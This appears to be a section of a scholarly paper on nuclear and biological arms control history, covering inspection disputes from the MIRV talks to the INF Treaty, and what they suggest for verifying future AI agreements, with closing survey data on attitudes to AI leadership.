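The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. President Richard Nixon had renounced the American programme in 1969, and his officials saw little military use for such weapons when the country already had nuclear ones. The lack of inspections in this treaty suggests that low stakes are not enough to make inspection acceptable.

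Low stakes probably made governments less insistent on inspection. They settled for a treaty they could not check, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Even after that programme came to light, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in a history cited by Coe and Vaynman, conclude that Washington mainly wanted to protect its own biodefence programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk.

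The American refusals therefore had little to do with winning a biological arms race. Laboratories that develop vaccines and defences use much of the same equipment and knowledge as those that develop weapons, so an inspector would have to look closely at permitted work and might still miss a violation. A government that has no wish to build biological weapons can still decide that such inspections are not worth the intrusion.

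### The attempt to ban multiple-warhead missiles

In August 1968 the United States began testing missiles that carried several warheads, each able to hit a different target. This technology, known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), multiplied the number of American warheads without requiring new missiles. It also made striking first more advantageous, because one missile could destroy several of the other side's missiles in their silos.

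The Soviet Union had nothing comparable. Kieninger writes that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped the new missiles would restore American nuclear superiority. Nixon recalled that the Cuban missile crisis had been "no contest" because the United States had ten times as many weapons. At a 1969 meeting, he said that the ability to strike first at enemy forces "can be an asset", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. That October he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on". He made all these remarks in private.

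Gerard Smith, head of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to stop the competition before either side deployed the missiles, but Nixon forbade him to present the idea to the Soviet delegation. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970) lists four negotiating positions that Nixon ordered officials to prepare in March 1970, only one of which included a ban. But Congress was pressing for a ban, and the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate halt to the deployment of new strategic weapons. So in April the administration offered Moscow a ban on condition that it accept on-site inspection. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger added the condition so that Moscow would refuse.

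The Soviet delegation replied with a different ban. That December the president's General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament suggested combining the two:

| | American offer | Soviet offer | Advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Production | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None | None |

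Each government's offer protected its own position. The American offer to ban tests would mainly have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up, because American engineers had already tested their warheads enough to trust them. It would also have let the United States continue to stockpile the new warheads. The Soviet offer would have let Soviet engineers continue testing while requiring the United States to stop making and deploying a weapon that already worked.

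Spiers (1970), writing at the State Department, advised in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a ban on deployment alone would need highly intrusive inspections, because nobody could count the warheads inside a missile from outside. But the United States could monitor a ban on flight tests without Soviet help, and the Soviet Union would have little confidence in deploying a weapon it could not test. Spiers wanted both sides to announce permitted missile flights in advance and conduct them on agreed ranges, which would make a forbidden test easier to spot.

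The advisory committee, whose members included a former secretary of state and a former NATO commander, agreed. It told Nixon that inspection would have "very doubtful value" in increasing confidence that Moscow was keeping to a ban. It also pointed out that the United States had never offered to ban flight tests without requiring inspection. It believed Washington had not yet proposed anything that met either side's minimum need for assurance against cheating.

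The administration publicly blamed Moscow. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which reads like a government briefing paper, says that the United States had tried to limit testing and deployment, "the most verifiable activities", while the Soviet Union wanted limits that required inspection and then refused to allow it. If testing and deployment were so easy to verify, it is unclear why the American offer also required inspectors.

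Some officials had sincere doubts about monitoring. In 1967, before Nixon took office, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had demanded inspections to police a test ban. In the 1969 meeting, the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, argued that the Soviet Union could deploy the missiles secretly and the United States could not. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Earle Wheeler, suggested that Moscow might hide its tests by using shorter-range missiles. The Defense Department also disagreed with Spiers about how far Soviet testing had advanced, and a test ban would have come too late if Soviet engineers had already learned enough. The military may therefore have wanted inspectors to catch cheating, while the White House hoped the demand would end the discussion.

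The Soviets may not have been serious either. Kissinger (1970) told the committee that Soviet negotiators had been "extremely coy" about their proposal and seemed to be making it as a formality. Spiers had also warned that the Soviets might reject a test ban that kept them from catching up. Nobody knows whether they would have accepted a test ban without inspections, because the United States did not offer one.

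SALT I placed no limits on multiple warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Spiers had predicted in 1970 that the United States would pull ahead in the early 1970s and that the Soviet Union would exploit its bigger missiles later in the decade. The largest Soviet missile could carry about seven times the payload of the American Minuteman, so it had room for many more warheads.

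In this case, belief in a lead made the leader demand more inspection. Someone who compared only how much verification the two governments asked for would have thought Nixon was keener on a ban. A demand for inspection is better evidence of willingness when the government would accept the same inspections at home and would still want the agreement if a less intrusive method were enough.

### Whether belief in superiority can prevent a deal

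Scholars disagree about how much beliefs about nuclear superiority matter. James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* (2018) that they influenced how willing the United States was to pursue arms control. According to Coe and Vaynman, Maurer emphasises that the United States wanted limits on the weapons in which the Soviet Union had the advantage. Coe and Vaynman reply that neither point explains why agreements are so rare, since even leaders who believe in superiority should want to achieve it at the lowest cost.

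Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how Pentagon officials thought the United States was ahead in missile defence technology, yet supported strict limits on missile defences in 1970 because Congress seemed unwilling to pay for more than two sites. When Congress later seemed willing to pay for more, they asked for four American sites for every Soviet one. These officials judged who would win an arms race by what their government was prepared to build as well as by who had the better technology.

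SALT I largely fits this pattern. *Special SALT BriefNotes* explains that multiple warheads were the only major American offensive programme under way, and that the United States had no plans to build more land-based missiles. The Soviet Union was building them quickly. The agreement slowed the Soviet programme by limiting launchers, but it did not limit warheads, so the American programme could continue.

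Coe and Vaynman's reply works if a deal could preserve the leader's superiority at a lower cost. A mutual ban on multiple warheads would have saved money but removed the advantage Nixon wanted. To keep that advantage cheaply, he needed the Soviet Union to agree to remain behind. Kissinger (1973), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, eventually gave Nixon an option of this kind. The Soviet Union would put no multiple warheads on its land-based missiles but would keep its larger number of missiles, and the United States would keep its lead in multiple warheads. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that a leader who believes in superiority should want such a deal. But the Soviet Union was about to deploy multiple warheads itself, so it had little reason to accept.

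Nixon's belief in American superiority therefore left him willing to accept deals, but only ones that preserved the American lead, and a rival that expected to catch up was unlikely to sign those. Coe and Vaynman leave this problem out of their model because they assume that both sides know how a race would turn out, which Nixon and Kissinger did not. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the five-year agreement even if Moscow deployed multiple warheads, and Kieninger argues that the two men misjudged how quickly the Soviet programme would advance.

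The role of inspection in this case is also hard to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's explanation of failed deals. Spiers and the advisory committee thought that a test ban needed no access. If they were right, the model would predict a deal, provided that both sides preferred a ban to a race. The failure fits the model much better if the Pentagon was right about the risk of secret tests. The surviving American documents do not establish which view of Soviet testing was correct, but they show that the White House had reasons to refuse a ban even if monitoring was adequate.

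The disagreement within the American government is more revealing than the comparison between countries, because the people who disagreed faced the same rival and the same weapon, and could draw on much of the same intelligence. Spiers, Smith and the advisory committee expected the American lead to be short and wanted a ban that the United States could monitor without inspectors. Nixon and Kissinger expected more from the lead and wanted to keep it. This is some evidence that beliefs about how long a lead will last can affect a government's willingness to negotiate.

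Other differences could also explain the split. Smith's job was to negotiate arms control, while Nixon wanted to tie progress in the talks to Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, changed sides without any obvious change in how he valued the lead. In June 1969 he accepted that a ban was in America's interest, but by September he opposed it, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defences well enough to give up the warheads designed to overcome them.

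## Cases in which leaders changed their minds

Laird's reversal on multiple warheads is hard to trace to a change in belief. Other leaders accepted limits or inspections they had once refused, and in several cases there is some evidence that their beliefs changed first. The best evidence comes from records made at the time. Much of the rest comes from memoirists and scientists who took part, and they had reason to remember their own arguments as important.

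| Who changed | Earlier view | Who argued against it | Later view | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders, on missile defence | Defences do not drive the arms race | Robert McNamara, then scientists from both countries | Unclear | Strict limits on missile defences, 1972 |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, on Reagan's missile defence programme | No nuclear cuts unless the United States limits it | Velikhov, Sakharov and Yakovlev | Some cuts can go ahead anyway | Separate talks on medium-range missiles, 1987 |
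| The Politburo, on inspection | Inspectors would learn military secrets | Shevardnadze and Grinevsky | They would mostly find waste and disorder | Inspections agreed in 1986 and 1987 |
| The Reagan administration, on inspection | Inspectors should go anywhere at any time | The CIA and other agencies | Soviet inspectors would learn too much | Narrower inspections, 1987 |
| Many in the US Congress, on nuclear tests | Nobody could verify a halt | American and Soviet scientists | Verification is possible | A law restricting tests, 1992 |

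### Missile defence, from Glassboro to the 1972 treaty

By 1967 McNamara, the US defence secretary, had concluded that missile defences would make neither superpower safer. He expected each side to respond to the other's defences by adding enough missiles to get through them, which would cost less than the defences. That June, President Lyndon Johnson had him explain his thinking to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States had made the case to Soviet leaders for limiting missile defences.

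Kosygin was not persuaded. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records his reply that offensive weapons had caused far more tension in the world than defences had. McNamara answered that he wanted to limit both, and Johnson repeated the point that afternoon. But Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, a claim on which the whole argument depended.

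Two days later Kosygin also raised political objections. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he offered to come back from Moscow with a team of experts but doubted that talks could achieve much while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Poor presentation may have contributed to the failure. In an August letter held by the National Security Archive (1967), Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, described a conversation with his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone, because the large audience at lunch had inhibited him. Thompson added that the lunch had ended before McNamara finished. Dobrynin also said that diplomats found it hard to argue for an agreement because its opponents could raise technical objections they couldn't answer. Thompson took these opponents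 to be the Soviet military.

Scientists could answer those objections. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2013) writes that American scientists made the same case to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government. Von Hippel also writes that Jeremy Stone, of the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted each side to very small missile defences and relied on satellites instead of inspectors to verify compliance.

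The American records and the scientists' recollections don't show whether Soviet political leaders came to believe McNamara's argument, and those leaders had other reasons to sign. The two governments concluded the treaty together with SALT I, so Kosygin got the limits on offensive weapons he had asked for at Glassboro. The Soviet Union had caught up in missile launchers by then. Even if Soviet leaders thought defences would work, they had reason to end that competition if they shared the Pentagon's view that American missile defence technology was ahead. Kosygin's objection about Vietnam was evidently not a firm condition, since Moscow signed in 1972 while the war was still going on.

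### Gorbachev and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The two sides resumed the argument in the 1980s with their roles reversed. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". A few months later a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about missile defence, but the Americans had not.

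From Moscow, SDI looked like a way for the United States to gain a nearly decisive advantage. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) says it suggested a scenario there in which the United States could threaten to destroy most Soviet missiles in a first strike and then shoot down the few fired in return.

Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who specialised in powerful lasers, did not think the American missile-defence system would work. In 1983 he led a critical review of similar Soviet proposals. The next year his colleagues Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin oversaw a report recommending an "asymmetric response", which meant defeating the American system with countermeasures instead of copying it. The American physicist Richard Garwin helped them identify its weaknesses. The huge laser stations that the United States planned to put in orbit would be easy targets, and the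 defences would struggle to tell real warheads from lightweight decoys.

Gorbachev heard these arguments early, since Velikhov was already advising him when he came to power in March 1985. That September he told *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy" but still dangerous, because it could speed up the arms race in every area. He also said that a system to defeat SDI would cost a tenth of what the Americans were spending.

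Yet at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev refused to agree to any nuclear cuts unless Reagan kept SDI within the limits of the ABM Treaty for ten years. If Velikhov had already convinced him that SDI could be countered cheaply, that belief cannot explain why he relaxed the condition four months later. A leader can doubt that a weapon will work and still worry about why a rival wants it. According to *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016), Gorbachev thought that Reagan's motives were peaceful but that hardliners in Washington wanted SDI as part of a first-strike strategy.

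The condition was also fairly new. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan noted that he and Gorbachev had committed in November 1985 to speeding up work on an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He called the decision at Reykjavik to link all the issues "a major step backward". When Gorbachev offered in February 1987 to negotiate on those missiles separately, he was partly returning to his earlier position.

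Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, argued for the change in public. In December 1986 Gorbachev let him return to Moscow after almost seven years of internal exile, and the following February he spoke at an international forum of scientists there. He said that SDI would never have much military value and that Gorbachev should take the chance to reduce nuclear weapons. Several Soviet strategists at the forum criticised him heavily. Von Hippel then presented his recommendation to Gorbachev at the Kremlin, and less than two weeks later the Politburo adopted part of it.

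Gorbachev credited the forum in his book *Perestroika*, published later that year. But he was writing for the public, and praise for independent scientists suited the image of openness he wanted to project. A more private source is the transcript of a conversation between Sakharov, Stone and von Hippel, which the Soviet secret police recorded and delivered to Gorbachev. Someone, perhaps Gorbachev, underlined parts of it. The underlined passages von Hippel lists are mostly about the nuclear balance, such as how far Soviet warheads lagged behind American ones, and do not include the advice about SDI.

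In internal records, Gorbachev and his adviser Alexander Yakovlev gave more weight to politics. The day before the Politburo met, Yakovlev urged Gorbachev in a memo to drop the link, mainly because of its effect on European and American public opinion. In a Politburo record held by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev says that dropping the link and cutting 1,000 powerful missiles would make the biggest impression on the outside world. He also complains that the Americans would use delays to "win time for developing their SDI", which suggests he still took the programme seriously.

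American politics had changed too. Reagan's party lost control of the Senate in November 1986. Congress limited SDI to research and development and rejected the administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow more testing. Von Hippel partly credits technical critics such as Garwin with making Congress sceptical. Scientists may therefore have influenced Gorbachev indirectly, by making the United States less likely to deploy the system.

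*Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) examined official Soviet documents and concluded that SDI caused serious concern but was not decisive in advancing the negotiations. This counts against the popular explanation that SDI forced Moscow to make concessions because the Soviet Union could not match it. Podvig (2013) had earlier argued that the programme undermined disarmament at every stage, and that Moscow responded by starting several projects to build better intercontinental missiles. This fits the scientists' account reasonably well. Gorbachev phased out most of the Soviet Union's own programmes to copy SDI, while Soviet missile designers worked on ways to defeat it.

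The scientists probably made the concession easier but did not determine when it came. The concession is also a weak test of what Gorbachev believed about SDI, because Soviet medium-range missiles could hit Europe but not most of the United States. Giving them up did little to reduce the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate against an American attack.

### Soviet secrecy and the inspection of missiles

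The separate talks produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which eliminated about 2,700 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not verify compliance well enough because the missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, which crews could move at night and hide. In the first round of talks, which collapsed in 1983, the United States had demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it expected inspectors to learn the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons.

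Soviet leaders first accepted on-site inspections in talks on conventional forces. European and North American governments had been negotiating in Stockholm since 1984 over ways to reduce the risk of surprise attack, but they could not agree on inspection. Coe and Vaynman describe a Politburo meeting in August 1986 at which Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator, argued that inspections would let the Soviet Union learn useful things about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would see "all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. Wheeler and colleagues report that he repeatedly accused Grinevsky of treason. The political members of the Politburo outvoted Akhromeyev, and the Stockholm agreement that September included on-site inspections.

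That summer, Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, began telling military leaders that the inspections the Americans wanted were "harmless enough". He later wrote that opposition to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Several Soviet agencies also reviewed the question and concluded that their earlier fears had been exaggerated.

Akhromeyev and Shevardnadze agreed that inspectors would find weakness, but they disagreed about how much harm this would do. Exposure threatened the generals' careers and budgets, but it might even help Gorbachev, because inspections would give him more oversight of the military and the arms industry. An enemy could in principle exploit the knowledge that Soviet divisions were in poor shape, a kind of risk the British Admiralty had also feared between the wars. But Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that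 Gorbachev did not think anyone would attack the Soviet Union. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, revealing weakness mattered less to him because he thought a war was unlikely.

Shevardnadze wrote his memoir after the policy had succeeded, so he had reason to make the old secrecy look foolish. The Politburo debate is better evidence because Akhromeyev, who complained there about shame, opposed inspection. If he had a strong case that inspection would expose secrets, that argument would have served him better.

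Once Moscow was willing to accept inspectors, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn in the United States about stealth aircraft, advanced radar or manufacturing methods. They nicknamed their original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections. By 1987 the Soviet side was proposing that inspectors go inside missile factories, while the United States wanted them to stay at the gates. Some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs, but papers by Vitalii Kataev, an arms control adviser to Gorbachev, show that officials were seriously preparing inspection proposals before Reykjavik.

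The hardest technical problem was how to inspect missile factories. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked similar and came from the same plant. Opening every canister that left the plant to check for SS-20s would have exposed the design of the SS-25.

American engineers found a way around this because the two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different dimensions. An X-ray sensor at the factory gate could measure the second stage through the closed canister and reveal almost nothing else. In late 1983, the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratory to study ways to monitor factory gates, and the laboratory built a full-scale site to test the equipment. Researchers hope to build similar tools for AI that would confirm one fact about a computer's work and conceal the rest.

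Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations despite the sensor, and Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. But the sensor detected enough to reassure the US government without revealing more than the Soviets would accept. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at the gates of one factory in each country and short-notice visits to declared sites.

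This sequence suggests that the two governments needed different things. The Politburo had accepted inspectors in principle before American engineers finished designing the sensor, so the sensor can't explain the first change in the Soviet position. It does help explain how the two sides agreed on the details. Verification was still the main dispute less than a month before the signing, when American negotiators were trying to exclude some of their own sites from inspection.

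### Demonstrations near the Soviet test site

Some scientists tried to change minds by carrying out an inspection before any treaty required one. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, partly because it said nobody could verify a halt. It also wanted to test warheads for new missiles and a laser for the Strategic Defense Initiative.

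The technical objection was already doubtful. In 1979 a group of seismometers in Norway had detected a half-kiloton chemical explosion at the main Soviet test site, 4,000 kilometres away, during an earthquake in the Pacific. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev the recording in July 1986.

Velikhov wanted an independent group to check that the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, turned out to be the only candidate able to go ahead. Within two months it set up the first of three seismic stations near the test site in Kazakhstan. When Velikhov reported this to the Politburo, many members disliked opening up without getting anything in return. According to Velikhov, Gorbachev then asked him whether the project should continue, and he answered that the Americans had already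 arrived.

The stations had more effect on Congress than on the White House. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, showed the first recording in the House of Representatives. The House later called for a one-year joint halt to testing if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections. But the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations resisted. In 1992 Bush accepted a law that permitted at most 15 more tests before a halt in 1996, because Congress had attached it to a funding bill that he did not want to veto. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, which had made new American warheads much less urgent.

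Better verification therefore removed an argument against a test ban, but the administration still wanted to test. The same thing happened with nuclear cruise missiles on ships, which American negotiators said inspectors could not tell from conventional ones. In 1989 the Soviet navy let American scientists detect the radiation from a warhead aboard a cruiser in the Black Sea. Soviet scientists detected it from a passing helicopter up to 70 metres away. The United States still agreed only to a political promise about missile numbers, with no inspections.

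Other visits corrected exaggerated fears. A 1985 Pentagon report described a site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan as a Soviet laser weapon for missile defence. When Soviet officials let Americans in in 1989, the visitors found a set of small lasers, the strongest producing 20 kilowatts. The United States was testing a laser of about a megawatt, about 50 times as powerful. An American weapons expert who saw the photographs called the Soviet lasers "toys". A government that fears a rival's lead can thus gain from inspection even without an agreement to enforce, but the rival has to be willing to look weak.

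Openness could also expose cheating. In 1987 Velikhov arranged for American congressmen and journalists to visit a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose location violated the ABM Treaty. In 1988 the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar.

### Fear of a shared disaster

In November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and von Hippel writes that Soviet intelligence mistook it for preparations for a real attack. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Reagan recalled in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn in these years that many Soviet leaders genuinely feared the United States.

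The scare may have made Reagan more eager to talk, but there is little sign that it changed his view of inspection. His administration kept demanding access anywhere at any time for several more years, then narrowed the demand to protect American secrets. Reagan was also slow to trust Moscow, writing in 1985 that Gorbachev was "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals". He had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since long before the scare.

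That same autumn, American and Soviet scientists announced calculations of "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the climate. If the calculations were right, a country that won a nuclear war could still starve, which is a strong argument against believing in victory. Sergei Kapitsa, a Soviet physicist with a popular television programme, explained the research to American audiences. But this publicity does not show that the calculations changed a political leader's decision. As historians describe them, neither Gorbachev's account of dropping the SDI link nor the Politburo's debate over Stockholm relied on the effects on climate.

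The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 is more likely to have influenced Gorbachev's position on inspection, because Soviet secrecy had made the disaster worse. Wheeler and colleagues argue that it strengthened his belief that he had to break with habits of suspicion and secrecy. They date his decision on the Stockholm inspections to the month after the accident, although the Politburo debate that Coe and Vaynman describe took place in August. The accident can't have prompted his wider policy, since he had already stopped nuclear tests and proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000.

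### Leadership, economic pressure and trust

Soviet policy may instead have changed because Gorbachev became leader in 1985, and the arguments may have succeeded only because he already wanted to hear them. Wheeler and colleagues note that his closest competitors for the post, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have been more confrontational. Velikhov and the seismologists would then have had no sympathetic leader to approach. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* defends the scientists' importance against the view that the Reagan administration deserves all the credit, and traces their work back to Khrushchev's time. The change of leader and the scientists' work could both have mattered, since Gorbachev's openness to advice determined whether the scientists had influence, and their advice shaped what he did.

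The Soviet economy was also in serious trouble. Wheeler and colleagues accept that Gorbachev might not have won support at home without this pressure, but they argue that it did not determine his choices. The Soviet Union could have cut spending without letting in inspectors. Economic pressure explains a wish to limit weapons better than it explains openness to inspection, which the generals opposed even though they knew the state of the economy.

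Wheeler and colleagues instead emphasise trust, arguing that Gorbachev accepted inspections because meeting Reagan in Geneva and Reykjavik had persuaded him that Reagan would not exploit them. They see his willingness to make himself vulnerable as the main sign of this trust. During 1987 he stopped making a missile agreement conditional on limits to SDI, accepted inspections of missile factories, and offered to remove the missiles from Asia as well as Europe, while the United States conceded little in return. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he also gave up the Oka, a newly deployed missile that the United States wanted the agreement to cover.

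Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser at the time, recalled that the US administration did not try to undermine the Soviet regime or boast about Soviet concessions, and that it kept negotiating despite disputes over human rights and spying. Not trying to undermine the regime probably mattered most for inspection, because Gorbachev had less reason than Saddam Hussein to fear that inspectors would help to overthrow him.

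The evidence that Gorbachev came to trust Reagan is weaker in records from the time than in later recollections. Chernyaev claimed that after Reykjavik Gorbachev never again spoke of Reagan as he had before. But in the Politburo discussion about untying the package, Gorbachev said that "Reagan's political game" was to secure political approval for SDI before leaving office. In April 1987 he met the US secretary of state, George Shultz, and accused the administration of "extortion". He then told the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new, although in his memoirs he called the meeting a milestone. He may have trusted Reagan not to start a war but still expected him to bargain hard, and that much trust would have been enough to make inspections seem safe.

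### Political upheaval as an opening

In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that doubt about a rival's intentions can make an intrusive agreement possible. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that states are more likely to sign one when a new leader, unrest or some other political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. States that already trust each other become less sure and "hedge" by writing down informal arrangements, with light monitoring. States that had expected each other to cheat start to think cooperation might work, but they risk it only with intrusive inspections.

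An invented example shows why inspections matter to hostile states. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to a state if its rival complies, and having no deal is worth 0. If the rival cheats, the state loses 10 without inspections but only 1 with them, because it can respond early. The state loses 1 to inspections, in money and secrets.

| Expected chance that the rival cheats | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
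|---|---|---|
| 90% | −8.6 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 2.5 |

A state that is almost certain its rival will cheat does not want a deal. If it becomes unsure, a deal with inspections is worth trying. If it becomes confident that the rival will comply, inspections are no longer worthwhile.

Vaynman may also be describing the same change as Wheeler and colleagues, since a state that lowers its estimate of the chance of cheating from 90 per cent to 50 becomes both more trusting and less certain about what the other side will do. But if trust keeps growing, Vaynman would expect less need for intrusive inspections, while Wheeler and colleagues think trust makes states more willing to accept them.

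Vaynman's main case is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had doubts too. In memos from late 1986, they tried to work out how Reagan would react to his falling popularity, his party's losses in Congress and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales. Direct evidence of what Soviet leaders concluded is scarce, but Vaynman infers that they must have wondered whether the United States had become serious about limits.

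Vaynman's earlier dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement* (2014), tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Both leadership changes and unrest made an agreement more likely, even after accounting for other causes. As she expected, the effect on monitoring depended on how friendly the two states had been beforehand. These statistics cannot show what a particular leader believed.

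The Stockholm agreement fits her theory nearly as well as the INF Treaty does, because it came from the same new Soviet leadership and included inspections that Moscow had never accepted before. The ABM Treaty is a poor example of hostile states taking a risk. It had no inspectors, and Soviet parity and satellites explain its timing better. The 1992 testing law followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, the greatest upheaval of all, but Congress imposed it on its own government without negotiating an inspection system.

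A change of leader is also not enough. Soviet leaders died in office in 1984 and 1985, and the first succession brought no agreement. Vaynman could reply that Konstantin Chernenko, who took over in 1984, gave foreigners little reason to expect a new policy. Reagan was sceptical even of Gorbachev at first, so American uncertainty probably grew as Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests, admitted seismologists and agreed in Stockholm to inspections.

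The winner-take-all belief would make such openings harder to use. In the example, inspections work because they reduce the loss from cheating from 10 to 1. If a government expected to lose 5 even from cheating it discovered early, a deal with inspections would be worth −1.5 at even odds. The government would then sign only if it put the chance of cheating below a third, instead of below 60 per cent. Neither superpower thought a few hidden medium-range missiles would decide the Cold War, so Reagan and Gorbachev could accept inspections that might miss some.

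## Surveys, experiments and war games

In the Cold War cases, leaders' beliefs often changed at about the same time as the balance of forces, the technology or the leaders themselves. Researchers can better separate the effects of these changes by asking people what they believe, or by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their reactions. No published study appears to test directly whether the winner-take-all belief makes people less willing to accept inspections. The closest evidence comes from exercises in which participants advised an imaginary American president about a Chinese AI programme.

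### Opinions about AI leads and agreements

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87 per cent of whom worked or had worked for the US government. When asked whether the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 61 per cent said yes, 10 per cent said no and 17 per cent were uncertain. Most of the others gave conditional support, and some of them doubted that anyone could design or enforce such agreements.

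This support is broad, but it is for limits on weapons. Someone could favour a ban on AI that launches nuclear missiles and still refuse to let Chinese inspectors see how American companies train their models. Respondents also had less confidence in international coordination than in any other safeguard against an AI catastrophe, with only 44 per cent thinking it would be effective. They had the most confidence in testing AI systems.

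Many of the practitioners had reasons both to want an agreement and to fear one. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and 54 per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. But they ranked the loss of American technological superiority to a rival's AI as the third-biggest military risk. The analysis is mainly descriptive, so it does not show whether the people who most feared losing superiority were the ones who opposed agreements. The sample may also over-represent cautious practitioners, because the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe.

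Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 per cent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22 per cent thought it not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call AI leadership important, by 54 to 34 per cent. However, people can want their country to lead for the sake of jobs or prestige without believing that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Americans were also three times as likely to say that China was ahead in AI as to say that the United States was. People who think their country is behind may favour inspections for that reason.

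A few questionnaires come closer to asking about the winner-take-all belief. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a question on how likely it is that some countries will gain a strategic advantage in AI that shifts world power towards authoritarianism. A follow-up asks how much losing an AI race would affect society, but neither question mentions inspections. *AI and the Next Global Order*, a Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire for experts, includes a question on how a binding AI treaty would change the distribution of AI capability. It would be more useful here to ask whether a more unequal distribution would make governments less willing to sign a treaty.

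According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, 66 per cent preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, but the prospect of China leading the world in AI weakened this support.

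That shift is some evidence that fear of coming second makes people less willing to accept restraint. But both polls concern domestic rules, which would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. A verified agreement would restrict China too, so the same fear might make people more willing to support it.

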